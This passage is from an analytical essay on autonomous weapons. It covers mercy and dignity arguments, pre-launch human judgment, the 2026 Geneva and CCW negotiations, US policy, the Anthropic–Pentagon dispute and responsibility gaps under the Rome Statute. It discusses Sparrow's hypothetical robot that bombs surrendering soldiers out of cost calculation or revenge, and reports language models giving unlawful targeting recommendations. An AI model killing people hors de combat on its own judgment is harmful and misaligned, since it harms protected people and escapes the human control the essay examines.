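Heller's best point is that much of modern war already leaves no room for mercy. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot see individual people well enough to spare them, and soldiers firing a barrage at an area do not know who is in it. An autonomous weapon that replaced the barrage would remove very little human discretion, and it might kill fewer people.

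But he also includes drone operators, whose targets he describes as little more than moving smudges on a screen. The Russian soldier's surrender to a drone crew near Bakhmut shows that this is no longer always true. Small drones now fly close enough for their crews to see a face or a limp. An AWS that replaced such a crew would remove far more opportunities for mercy than one that replaced an artillery crew.

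### Mercy as a rule

If the problem is that machines spare nobody, engineers could program them to spare some people. The drone in the village might have a rule against attacking a lawful target who is holding no weapon, moving away from the front and not near any friendly troops he could harm. If the software detected these conditions, it would spare the limping man on his way home.

Such a rule would have saved the soldier Orwell spared only if someone had anticipated his situation. He was probably carrying a message, so a rule about unarmed men leaving the front might not have applied to him. A designer could add an exception for half-dressed soldiers, but Orwell responded to a detail that nobody had listed in advance.

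Engineers might instead train the machine on examples of mercy, so that it could recognise new cases. They would first have to fill in the missing records of soldiers who chose not to fire. Shany and Shereshevsky also warn that a machine built to mimic human behaviour could copy fear, revenge and hatred along with restraint. Engineers could remove the cruel examples, but they would then have to decide which of the remaining killings showed too little mercy.

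The enemy would also learn the rule. If drones spared men without weapons in their hands, soldiers could leave their rifles at one position and collect others at the next. An army could keep the rule secret, but then the people it protected would not know they might be spared. Governments would have little incentive to accept these drawbacks, and Shany and Shereshevsky see few signs that any state plans to build such a weapon.

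A rule that made drones spare fighters, if it worked, would largely answer the argument about outcomes. If drones spared as many fighters as soldiers do and killed fewer civilians, nobody could object that they killed people whom soldiers would have spared. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that this would weaken their argument. They are less sure that it would answer the argument from choice, because the drones' acts of mercy would follow a script that someone wrote earlier.

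A thought experiment can test what they value about choice. Suppose engineers made the drone spare one lawful target in fifty at random. Neither the commander nor the target could then be sure that the drone would kill. Yet it would be strange to call this merciful, or to think that it restored what Orwell had. The value of the freedom to spare must therefore come from more than uncertainty. It seems to come from a person's ability to see someone and respond to what they see.

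If that is right, no rule can fully replace a soldier's freedom to spare someone. A rule can still be humane, because a government that orders its drones to spare certain people has itself chosen to use less force than the law allows. For the person targeted, a rule that reliably spares people like him may well be better than a soldier who could show mercy but rarely does.

### The argument from dignity

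Heyns, a former UN expert on extrajudicial executions, reaches a similar conclusion on human rights grounds. He argues that machines should not choose targets even if they do it better than people. He would allow weapons under meaningful human control, which can include control at an early stage of the decision.

The philosopher Peter Asaro has argued that IHL implicitly requires a deliberate human decision before anyone uses lethal force. His argument begins with the right to life, which forbids arbitrary killing. People have no authority to use lethal force without deliberating, so they cannot give a machine that authority. Asaro also holds that human judgment is part of what justice is, and that "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes." On this view, killing without that judgment is arbitrary even if the target is lawful.

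Heyns compares an AWS to a mandatory death penalty. Human rights bodies object when a legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, because a judge should consider the particular person. A commander who activates an AWS likewise approves killings in the abstract. Heyns adds that the weapon's targets become objects for destruction, with no chance to appeal to an enemy's humanity. He concedes that such appeals seldom succeed in modern war, but argues that existing weapons have not completely removed the hope that one might.

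The comparison with the death penalty is only partly convincing. A condemned prisoner is helpless, and the state has time to consider the case. In war, IHL lets soldiers attack enemy fighters because they belong to the enemy's forces, without considering what each deserves. If killing by general criteria were always arbitrary, much ordinary fighting would be too. The comparison works better when a force controls an area and has time to identify and perhaps arrest one person.

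Heller objects that dignity arguments treat the machine as if it made a decision. In his view, the people who program and activate it decide to kill, just as a bomber crew does. He is right, but this does not fully answer Heyns, because those people have decided to kill a type of person without anyone considering the individual who is about to die.

Heller is more persuasive about the victim's experience. Someone hit by a missile usually cannot know whether a person or a machine aimed it. He also cites writers who think some people would prefer a machine, because it cannot hate them for their race or look at them and refuse pity. A quick death from an accurate machine might be less terrible than a slow one from a badly aimed bullet. People could reasonably disagree about which death is less dignified.

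Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist, reviewed the dignity arguments in 2019 and found several ways autonomous weapons could be said to violate dignity. But she concluded that other weapons and technologies do so too, and that the word has several meanings. She advised critics to use several kinds of argument against autonomous weapons instead of relying on dignity alone. Her advice is sensible because "dignity" can refer to the victim's status, the attacker's state of mind or the victim's hope of mercy, and an argument for one does not automatically support the others.

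The argument has had some influence on human rights law. In 2019, the UN Human Rights Committee, whose members then included Heyns and Shany, said that AWS "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life, and that states should not develop or use them unless they are shown to conform with that right. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that human rights law could therefore require human control, which IHL does not clearly do. They admit that the committee gave no definite answer, that states may reject the idea, and that better protection of civilians could outweigh the requirement.

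### Killing that the law excuses

Eggert (2022), in *Handle With Care*, makes an argument that does not rely on dignity. She points out that a soldier can fully obey IHL and still kill people who have done nothing to lose their right to life. The law gives Russian soldiers invading Ukraine the same permission to kill enemy soldiers as it gives the Ukrainians defending it. It also permits some incidental civilian deaths on either side. Eggert considers many of these killings morally wrong because she thinks no harm is proportionate to an unjust aim.

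Eggert thinks the law has good reasons to permit some wrongful killings when people do the fighting. Soldiers may be acting under duress, may believe their government's lies, and have little chance to work out who deserves what on a battlefield. It would be unfair to forbid people in that position to defend themselves. A robot is under no duress and has no life to defend, so Eggert concludes that these reasons don't apply to robots. A machine that complied perfectly with IHL could therefore still kill wrongfully on a large scale.

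Heller quotes Eggert as one of those who think killing is ethical only if the killer suffers psychologically, but this misses her point. Eggert mentions the difficulties soldiers face because these can excuse soldiers, and she does not claim that suffering makes a killing right.

Eggert considers a better objection. The person who activates an AWS may be a frightened conscript who believes the war is just. If duress and deception excuse him when he fires a rifle, they presumably also excuse him when he launches a drone. Eggert replies that a law that suits human fighters does not necessarily suit killing by machines. That may be so, but the law also treats both sides alike for a practical reason. Each side usually believes its own cause is just, and would still believe this if both sides used robots.

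Eggert's argument therefore doesn't show that AWS should follow different rules from other weapons, and she takes no final position on a ban. It does show why a government cannot defend an AWS simply by proving that it complies with IHL. Soldiers can also obey IHL while fighting in an unjust war, but unlike a drone, a soldier who comes to think the war is unjust can sometimes refuse to fight.

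## Human judgment before a weapon is switched on

A drone with no human in or on the loop cannot refuse to fire when an order looks wrong, as a soldier can, so any human judgment has to come before the launch. Engineers exercise it when they design the weapon, officers when they choose a target profile and limit the area, the time and the number of attacks, and a commander when deciding whether to launch. All of them are judging future attacks on people they have not seen.

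### Design and target profiles

Engineers determine what the weapon can detect. If they fit a drone with a camera that works only in daylight, no commander can make it recognise raised hands at night. They also choose the weapon's defaults, such as whether it holds fire when two sensors give conflicting readings and whether it abandons the attack when it loses track of its position. They can make these choices carefully because they are not under fire, and one good default can protect people in every later attack.

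Engineers may finish their work years before an attack, when the war has not yet begun. They can make a weapon generally cautious, but they cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage in a particular street, because they don't know what either will be.

In the September 2026 debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Britain's delegate warned that focusing on a single moment of responsibility would overlook controls that armed forces put in place earlier in a weapon's life. The warning is fair because early controls make a commander's later judgment more reliable, though they cannot replace it.

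The choice of target profile probably affects humane treatment more than any other decision, because it determines whether the weapon searches for people. A drone that searches for a particular radar signal never has to judge whether a limping person is wounded. In August 2026, the ICRC proposed two rules on this point for a future treaty. One would prohibit AWS that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The other would limit AWS to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

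The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, including the law that protects the wounded and those who surrender. It also fears that police forces would adopt these weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals would obtain them. The last two concerns are about use outside war, and a government could try to address them with export controls. The first is harder to address because an enemy soldier may be trying to surrender even on a fenced strip of border with no civilians.

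A profile can be more or less specific. An officer who sends drones against a tank company that scouts have just found has made a judgment about those particular tanks, while an officer who enters "tanks" has made one only about a category. According to the United Nations transcript, the GGE's chair drew this distinction when explaining the definition of AWS to delegates, contrasting a formation that the attackers have identified themselves with a class of targets from which the system selects. The officer cannot tell from either profile whether one of the tanks will be parked beside a school when the drone arrives.

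### Limits on area, time and number of attacks

Limits on area and time work by reducing the number of people the weapon meets. Suppose that people who would wrongly match the profile turn up at a steady rate of r per square kilometre per hour, independently of one another. If the drone searches an area A for a time T, the chance that it meets at least one of them is:

1 − e^(−rAT)

With r = 0.05, a drone that searches 4 square kilometres for 2 hours has about a 33% chance of meeting at least one such person. If the commander halves both the area and the time, the chance falls to just under 10%.

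A limit on the number of attacks caps the harm and lets people examine what happened before they send another drone, but it does not make any single attack more likely to be right. In the earlier example of a town, only about half the people the drone flagged were lawful targets. A drone limited to one attack there has about an even chance of attacking the wrong person, and one limited to ten will attack about five people who are not lawful targets.

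All of this assumes that the rate r stays the same. If shelling in the next village drives families into the search area, r could rise tenfold within an hour, and limits that seemed strict when they were set would be far too loose. Limits also don't take account of any particular person's circumstances. The drone found the limping man after seventy minutes, so a one-hour limit would have saved him, but only by luck, because the commander who set it would have known nothing about him.

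A time limit is more dependable if the weapon enforces it. The December 2025 draft of the Geneva text (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) called for states to ensure that people could deactivate an AWS in time, or that it could destroy or disable itself. A timer is the better safeguard for a weapon that nobody is watching, because it works without a radio link or somebody with a reason to send a stop command.

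### The decision to launch

The commander who orders the launch is usually the last person who knows both the place and the mission. They can ask who lives there, what the attack would achieve, whether another weapon would do less harm and whether a patrol could make an arrest instead. The decision to launch comes closer than any earlier decision to the judgment that international humanitarian law describes.

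The main weakness of human judgment before a weapon is switched on is that the information gets old. If there is a 10% chance each hour of some change that would have led the commander to refuse, the chance that the decision is still sound is 81% after two hours (0.9²) and 28% after twelve.

A commander who approves a whole search also has to judge its attacks together, and so can approve a strike that might fail the proportionality rule by itself. Suppose the drone will probably kill ten fighters in several attacks, one of which will also kill a family of four. Four civilian deaths for ten fighters may seem acceptable for the mission as a whole. But the strike that kills the family kills only one fighter, a private, and a commander who had to approve it separately might well refuse.

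The commander also needs to know how the weapon performs to judge well whether to switch it on. If nobody has measured how often the drone mistakes a surrendering soldier for an armed one, even a conscientious commander can only guess at that risk.

### Whether the law requires a person to judge each attack

States agree that IHL places its duties on states and people, and the December draft adds "not on machines". They disagree about what this means for a weapon that selects its own targets.

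The international lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti make the strictest argument in *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* (2016). They draw on administrative law, which governs how officials use public power. An official who has discretion, for example over whether to deport someone, must consider the case rather than follow a rigid rule fixed in advance. Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that a state at war owes a similar duty to the people it has the power to kill. Because an AWS only carries out a decision that someone made earlier, a state that uses one does not exercise discretion at the time of the attack. On this view, the killing is unlawful even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than soldiers would.

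Like Heyns's comparison with the death penalty, this one suits an occupying army hunting for individuals better than a battle between two armies. A gun crew may lawfully fire at a trench that an observer last saw ten minutes ago, and nobody reconsiders the decision while the shell is in the air. If the law forbade every decision made in advance, it would forbid much ordinary artillery fire.

In *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, then both at the US Naval War College, found no rule in international humanitarian law (IHL) that requires a human in the loop. They argued that people still make the important judgments because they set the software's thresholds, decide how much a target is worth and order the mission. The weapon could then estimate the likely civilian harm and compare it with values that people had set beforehand. Jensen, who holds that IHL is meant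 to give victims the best protection possible, argued in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error) in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) that existing law does not require human judgment.

The treaty's rules cover what an attacker does and expects before an attack, so the idea that only results matter, taken literally, does not fit them. Suppose a commander launches a drone over the village without asking who lives there, and by luck it kills two fighters and nobody else. The commander has still skipped the precautions that Article 57 requires. The proportionality rule likewise depends on the harm an attacker expects, whatever happens afterwards.

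Someone therefore has to make the judgment beforehand, and Schmitt and Thurnher's account includes people who do. The practical disagreement is about how much a single judgment can cover. The ICRC told the GGE in September that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. This position is less strict than the ICRC's critics sometimes suppose. The ICRC attributed the same point to Switzerland, Ireland and France.

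If "a specific attack" means everything that follows from one activation, a commander could approve fifty strikes across a province at once and still formally satisfy this test. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits bombardments that treat several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. By analogy, a commander should not be able to treat fifty scattered targets in a town as a single attack just because one weapon, or one order, will strike them all. The rule would not stop a similar mission over an empty desert, where the danger to civilians is much smaller.

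The states that spoke in September mostly accepted that people can exercise judgment before activation. Canada said that control could be direct or indirect, and that people could exercise it before or during an attack. Israel listed system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate as ways to exercise judgment without continuous supervision. Singapore objected to a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation, pointing out that in air defence the threat may arrive within seconds.

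These statements count against Lieblich and Benvenisti's reading as a description of current law. The better view is that IHL requires a person to judge each attack in advance, with enough information to expect lawful effects, but does not clearly require a person to judge each strike. Bangladesh warned, however, that "indirect" control must not let human involvement become merely remote or procedural.

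### What the Geneva text kept and lost

The GGE spent three years drafting elements for a possible agreement on AWS. It adopted them by consensus in a report dated 4 September 2026, which also contains the group's definition.

The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To ensure this, a human would have had to assess the legal obligations, and states would have had to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and keep the weapon within a defined perimeter. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes the adopted report as "significantly watered down". The report kept the principle that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment but omitted several of the details.

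| Subject | December 2025 draft | Report adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
| Changes to the mission | No significant changes by the system without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning | A limit tied to mission parameters, apparently kept in some form |
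| Stages covered | Design, development and use | References to design and development removed |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular IHL | IHL only, according to Human Rights Watch; international law applicable in armed conflict, according to the chair |

Delegates argued at length over the new word order in the first row. Israel said that "human judgment and control", as a single concept, could be read as requiring ongoing human control. With the words reversed, "human" describes only the judgment, so the control could come from software. Human Rights Watch urged delegates to attach "human" to both words, and Portugal argued that control must be inherently human. Britain replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

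The duty to have due regard for ethics was weak, because a commander could have satisfied it by thinking about the matter and attacking anyway. It would still have given lawyers and officers a reason to ask about attacks that are lawful but merciless, such as the killing of the limping man on his way home. The Martens Clause binds states regardless of what the report contains, but it is little help in such a case.

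Machine learning during a mission could undo every kind of judgment described so far, as it can undo a legal review. In a statement to delegates on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch praised the draft for ensuring that only a human could change the target and mission parameters.

Some of that protection seems to have survived. A few hours before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. Turkey would hardly have needed to say this if the paragraph placed no limit on what the system could do by itself. But the statement is only indirect evidence, because it did not mention learning. It also shows that at least one government will read the limit narrowly.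 On such a reading, a drone that learned to recognise tanks covered in tyres might still be within its authorised mission to destroy tanks.

Human Rights Watch also reports that all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed. In August, the ICRC had called the requirements on testing, predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control. That seems right, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do cannot judge an attack by it in advance.

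Russia and the United States pressed for most of these cuts. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), summarising a Washington Post investigation, describes about 15 hours of changes behind closed doors. Each country brought about ten lawyers, making its delegation nearly twice the size of others. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had proposed important deletions at the last minute, which supports this account, though Austria did not name them.

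NV reports that the two countries removed a provision requiring people to verify AI-identified military targets before a strike. This deletion is harder to interpret because the provision, taken literally, would have put a human back in the loop and ruled out AWS altogether, and the December draft contained nothing so strict.

Even the remaining measures may not be firm duties. In the September debate, the ICRC insisted that every listed measure was required for every AWS and that only the details could vary, while Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. Turkey said the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing IHL. The report is not binding, so for now each government can act on its own interpretation.

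### The November 2026 Review Conference

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty under which the GGE works, were to decide the next step. They met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties start negotiating a binding protocol on AWS.

The proposal had wide support. According to JURIST, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. Two months earlier, in September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 that supported negotiations. The larger count includes states that were only open to the idea, so the two figures do not show that 22 more states came to support negotiations.

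But the convention works by consensus, which in practice gives every party a veto. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that IHL already governs these weapons, and its procedural objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. At a preparatory session in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia had accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with IHL but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought AWS could reduce harm in war. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, also lists Israel among the opponents of binding rules.

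In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the tone is partisan, but the account gives a specific sequence of changes. The "protocol" became an "instrument". At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the text proposed to "elaborate" an instrument and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

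That is roughly what they adopted. The GGE will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

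The mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, which asked only for elements of an instrument. But it seems likely to end the same way, since Russia and the United States will have the same veto in 2028. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention. States did this with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, and more than 150 of them joined the resulting ban. The United States, Russia and China did not, and they would probably stay out of a separate treaty on AWS too, at least at first.

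### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" in US policy

Without a treaty, national rules matter more. The best known is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not specify what level is appropriate. In a 2018 paper for the GGE, the United States explained that the word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no single level suits every weapon and situation. It added that judgment over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon. The directive therefore does not prohibit weapons with no human in the loop, although many people believe it does.

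It does set up a demanding procedure. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions. If the weapon cannot complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. Human-supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden attack are exempt from this senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

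The requirements on time and area are close to those the ICRC wants for all AWS, and more concrete than much of the Geneva text. But the directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, which has asked only to be told of changes. The directive also gives foreign civilians no rights they could enforce.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, this weakness became part of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude models the US military was already using on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to most military uses but not to the mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

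In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons with no human in the loop might one day prove critical to national defence, but said that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. The company offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, and that law and policy already dealt with the matter. They objected to a supplier deciding how the armed forces may use what they have bought. In their view, a commander should not have to worry during an operation about whether a company's terms allow it.

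Both sides had a point. Elected governments are more accountable than companies, and it would be odd for the limits on a country's weapons to depend on which supplier won a contract. But "all lawful purposes" is a weak limit where the law is in dispute. No treaty bans AWS, and the directive allows them after review. If the Pentagon had no interest in such weapons, it would have lost little at the time by accepting the exception. Test results also support Amodei's claim about reliability. Even the best language model in Li and colleagues' targeting test gave unlawful recommendations in about 8% of cases.

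On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company would be labelled a risk to the military supply chain. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Its published terms bar the use of its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and cite the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. The protection therefore extends only as far as the policy, which does not require human control of every weapon.

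Under the ban, agencies had six months to phase out the products. US forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to the Washington Post investigation that NV summarises. If people then decided on each strike, the chatbot's use was decision support, which neither of Anthropic's exceptions covered.

Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply-chain designation while it considered the company's challenge. Anthropic could then work with other federal agencies but was still excluded from Pentagon contracts, and neither court had decided whether a supplier may refuse to let its models control an autonomous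 weapon system.

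## Blame and criminal guilt when no person chose the target

Careful human judgment before a launch does not always prevent a wrongful killing. Suppose a drone kills a soldier who has surrendered, even though its engineers tested it, an official reviewed it and the commander launched it within the approved limits. A soldier who deliberately shot the same man would be guilty of a war crime, but here nobody chose him as a target. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a wrong for which no person can fairly be blamed.

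People often blame each other morally for carelessness, but most war crimes require a more culpable state of mind (mens rea), such as intent or knowledge. A state may also have to pay compensation for a wrong even if none of its soldiers is criminally guilty.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) developed the argument using civilian machines such as elevators and robot pets. He held that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. If a candle burns down a house, people blame whoever lit it, because everyone knows candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, they blame the manufacturer.

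A machine that learns while in use upsets this division. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that adapts to office traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since the sale. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias thought society could not do without such machines and would have to find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

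Matthias's argument is weaker for a weapon whose software stays fixed after testing. Nobody may be able to explain why the weapon attacked a particular person, but its users can know roughly how often it attacks the wrong person. Matthias dismissed such statistics because they do not guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. They offer no such guarantee, but people who use dangerous things seldom have one, and they are still responsible for the risks they take.

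The best-known version of the argument for weapons is in Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagines an intelligent aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It makes no mistake about who they are. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or wants revenge for other robots. His argument then runs as follows:

1. An army fights justly only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes.
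2. The programmers cannot answer for these deaths if they warned the buyers of the risk, or if the machine has learned to make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot answer for them, because orders influence the machine's choices but do not determine them.
4. The machine cannot answer for them, because punishment requires suffering and a machine cannot suffer in the relevant way.
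5. Armies should therefore not use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. An army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents happen in every war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to bear the blame.

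The premise about the commander is the weakest, and Sparrow limits it. He accepts that if a weapon is autonomous only because its actions are hard to predict, it may be close enough to long-range artillery for the officer who fires it to remain responsible. The robot in his argument has beliefs and values of its own, which the drone that found the limping man lacks. A weapon controlled by one of today's AI agents would be closer to Sparrow's robot, since these agents can form plans that their developers did not foresee. But for most weapons now in use or being tested, his comparison with artillery suggests that the commander is responsible.

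### Accepted risk, shared blame and ordinary accidents

Armed forces usually say that a commander who launches a weapon accepts the risk that it will go wrong. Sparrow argues that if a "smart" weapon really chooses its own targets, the army would be punishing the commander for something the commander did not control.

But a commander can lack control over a particular strike and still control the risk. Suppose tests show that a type of drone attacks 5% of the surrendering soldiers it meets, and the commander expects the drones to meet 20 of them in a month. If the errors are independent, the chance that the drones will attack at least one is:

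1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The commander knows that someone will probably die, though not who, and can keep the drones on the ground. Himmelreich (2019) also rejects the claim that commanders have too little control over the harm an autonomous weapon inflicts to be responsible for it.

This reply makes the commander responsible for taking a risk, which is usually a lesser wrong than deciding to kill a prisoner. If the mission was important enough and no safer weapon was available, taking the risk may not have been wrong. Wood and Rebera point out, however, that using an opaque system may be negligent if its users can foresee that its unpredictability will lead to dangerous outcomes. A commander can therefore be blamed for launching a drone whose error rate nobody has measured, even though nobody could have predicted the particular error.

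Several people can also share the blame. Amoroso (2017), in *Jus in bello and jus ad bellum arguments against autonomy in weapons*, lists the programmer, the manufacturer, the procurement official, the legal reviewer, the commander and political leaders, among others. He thinks that involving so many people makes it harder to determine who is responsible. This is the "problem of many hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but no member individually deserves the blame. Ordinary air strikes already have this problem. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how the analyst who estimates civilian casualties can blame pressure from the commander, while the commander can blame the analyst's estimate.

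Having many people involved in a strike makes blame hard to assign mainly when each of them did almost everything right. If the engineers never tested the drone in fog, the official approved it without asking about fog, and the commander launched it on a foggy morning despite a warning, all of them are to blame. The engineers' carelessness does not reduce the commander's fault. But if each person made a small, understandable mistake that would have been harmless alone, perhaps nobody deserves serious blame. An army can make that outcome less likely by naming one officer who must know the weapon's error rates and sign for them before each operation.

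Heller replies that the gap is ordinary. A soldier commits no crime by attacking a civilian vehicle that he genuinely believes is an enemy tank, or by firing a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. In Heller's view, gaps created by AWS matter only if they are larger than those that already exist.

"Larger" could refer to the number of civilian deaths for which nobody is guilty, or to their share of all civilian deaths. Suppose soldiers in a campaign would kill 10 civilians on purpose and 40 by honest mistake, while drones in their place would kill 20, all by mistake. The number would fall from 40 to 20, but the share would rise from 80% to 100%. The lower number is clearly better for people who live near the fighting, but that does not mean the army should stop looking for someone to blame for the 20 deaths.

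Bo accepts that a responsibility gap already exists but objects to treating it as inevitable. She argues that armies can use the word "mistake" to conceal failures in how they choose targets, and that AI adds more places for such failures to occur. She also doubts that anyone can compare the gaps reliably, since human and machine errors cause one another and there are few statistics on human errors in targeting. Heller's argument is effective against a ban based only on the responsibility gap, but an army can't call a death an accident if it knew its drones made that particular mistake and did nothing about it.

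### Whom people blame in experiments

Experiments on blame show that many people will judge a machine morally, but not always as they would judge a person. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle and colleagues (2019) ran three surveys in which participants read about an AI, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot who could launch a missile at a terrorist compound and risk a child's life, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. Of the participants asked about the AI, 72% were comfortable judging it morally, compared with 51% of those asked about the drone.

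Those who were comfortable applied the same standard to people and machines, and more than 80% said that the agent should launch. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) found the same pattern in their summary of research on life-and-death decisions. But participants blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, and this difference was weaker for the machines. The researchers' explanation is that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, which can justify launching, and are less inclined to see a machine that way.

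These results exclude people who refused to judge the machines, including about half of those asked about the drone. The dilemma also differs from the cases at issue here because most participants thought launching was right. Markus Kneer and Markus Christen tested a closer case, Sparrow's story of the surrendering column, on people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Many were willing to hold the autonomous weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it.

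This is a reason for concern, though it doesn't make the weapon a proper object of blame. If the public blames the drone, a careless commander may escape criticism. Institutions have sometimes made the opposite error. Bo cites studies of aviation accidents in which automated systems took over more of the flying while responsibility remained with the pilot. An army that wanted to protect its weapons programme could similarly blame the officer who pressed the button and ignore the people who approved a faulty drone.

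### What the Rome Statute requires

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), defines the main war crimes. Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge unless a rule provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A separate document, the Elements of Crimes, helps judges interpret each offence. The table summarises the crimes most relevant to an AWS in a war between states.

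| Crime | What the accused must have done | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking civilians | Directed an attack at civilians, whether or not it hurt anyone | Intended civilians to be the object of the attack |
| Excessive attack | Launched an attack that would cause clearly excessive civilian harm | Knew that it would cause such harm and that the harm would be clearly excessive |
| Killing a person hors de combat | Killed or wounded someone who was out of the fight | Knew the facts that put the person out of the fight |
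| Denying quarter | Declared or ordered that there should be no survivors, while in command of the forces addressed | Did so to threaten the enemy or to fight on that basis |

Some of these crimes are much narrower than the IHL rules behind them. An attack is unlawful if the attacker should expect excessive civilian harm, but the crime requires the attacker to know that the harm will be "clearly" excessive. Experts disagree widely about how many deaths are acceptable, so a prosecutor could prove this only in extreme cases. Gaeta (2024) points out in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that the Statute's list for civil wars does not include excessive attacks.

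The main dispute is about recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Many legal systems have a similar idea, dolus eventualis, in which a person foresees a possible harm and accepts it. On Gaeta's reading, the ICTY's 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, seems to have required intent only for the attack itself and accepted recklessness about whether the people attacked were civilians. The Elements of Crimes require intent for both. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the ICC kept to the strict approach in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, and refused to hold people guilty for merely foreseeing and accepting a risk.

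Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) argues for a wider reading of the crime of attacking civilians because it would better reflect the guilt of someone who knowingly accepts that an AI-supported attack may kill civilians. Gaeta quotes her as saying that either "intentionally" covers at least the most serious forms of risk-taking, or most indiscriminate attacks are not crimes under the Statute.

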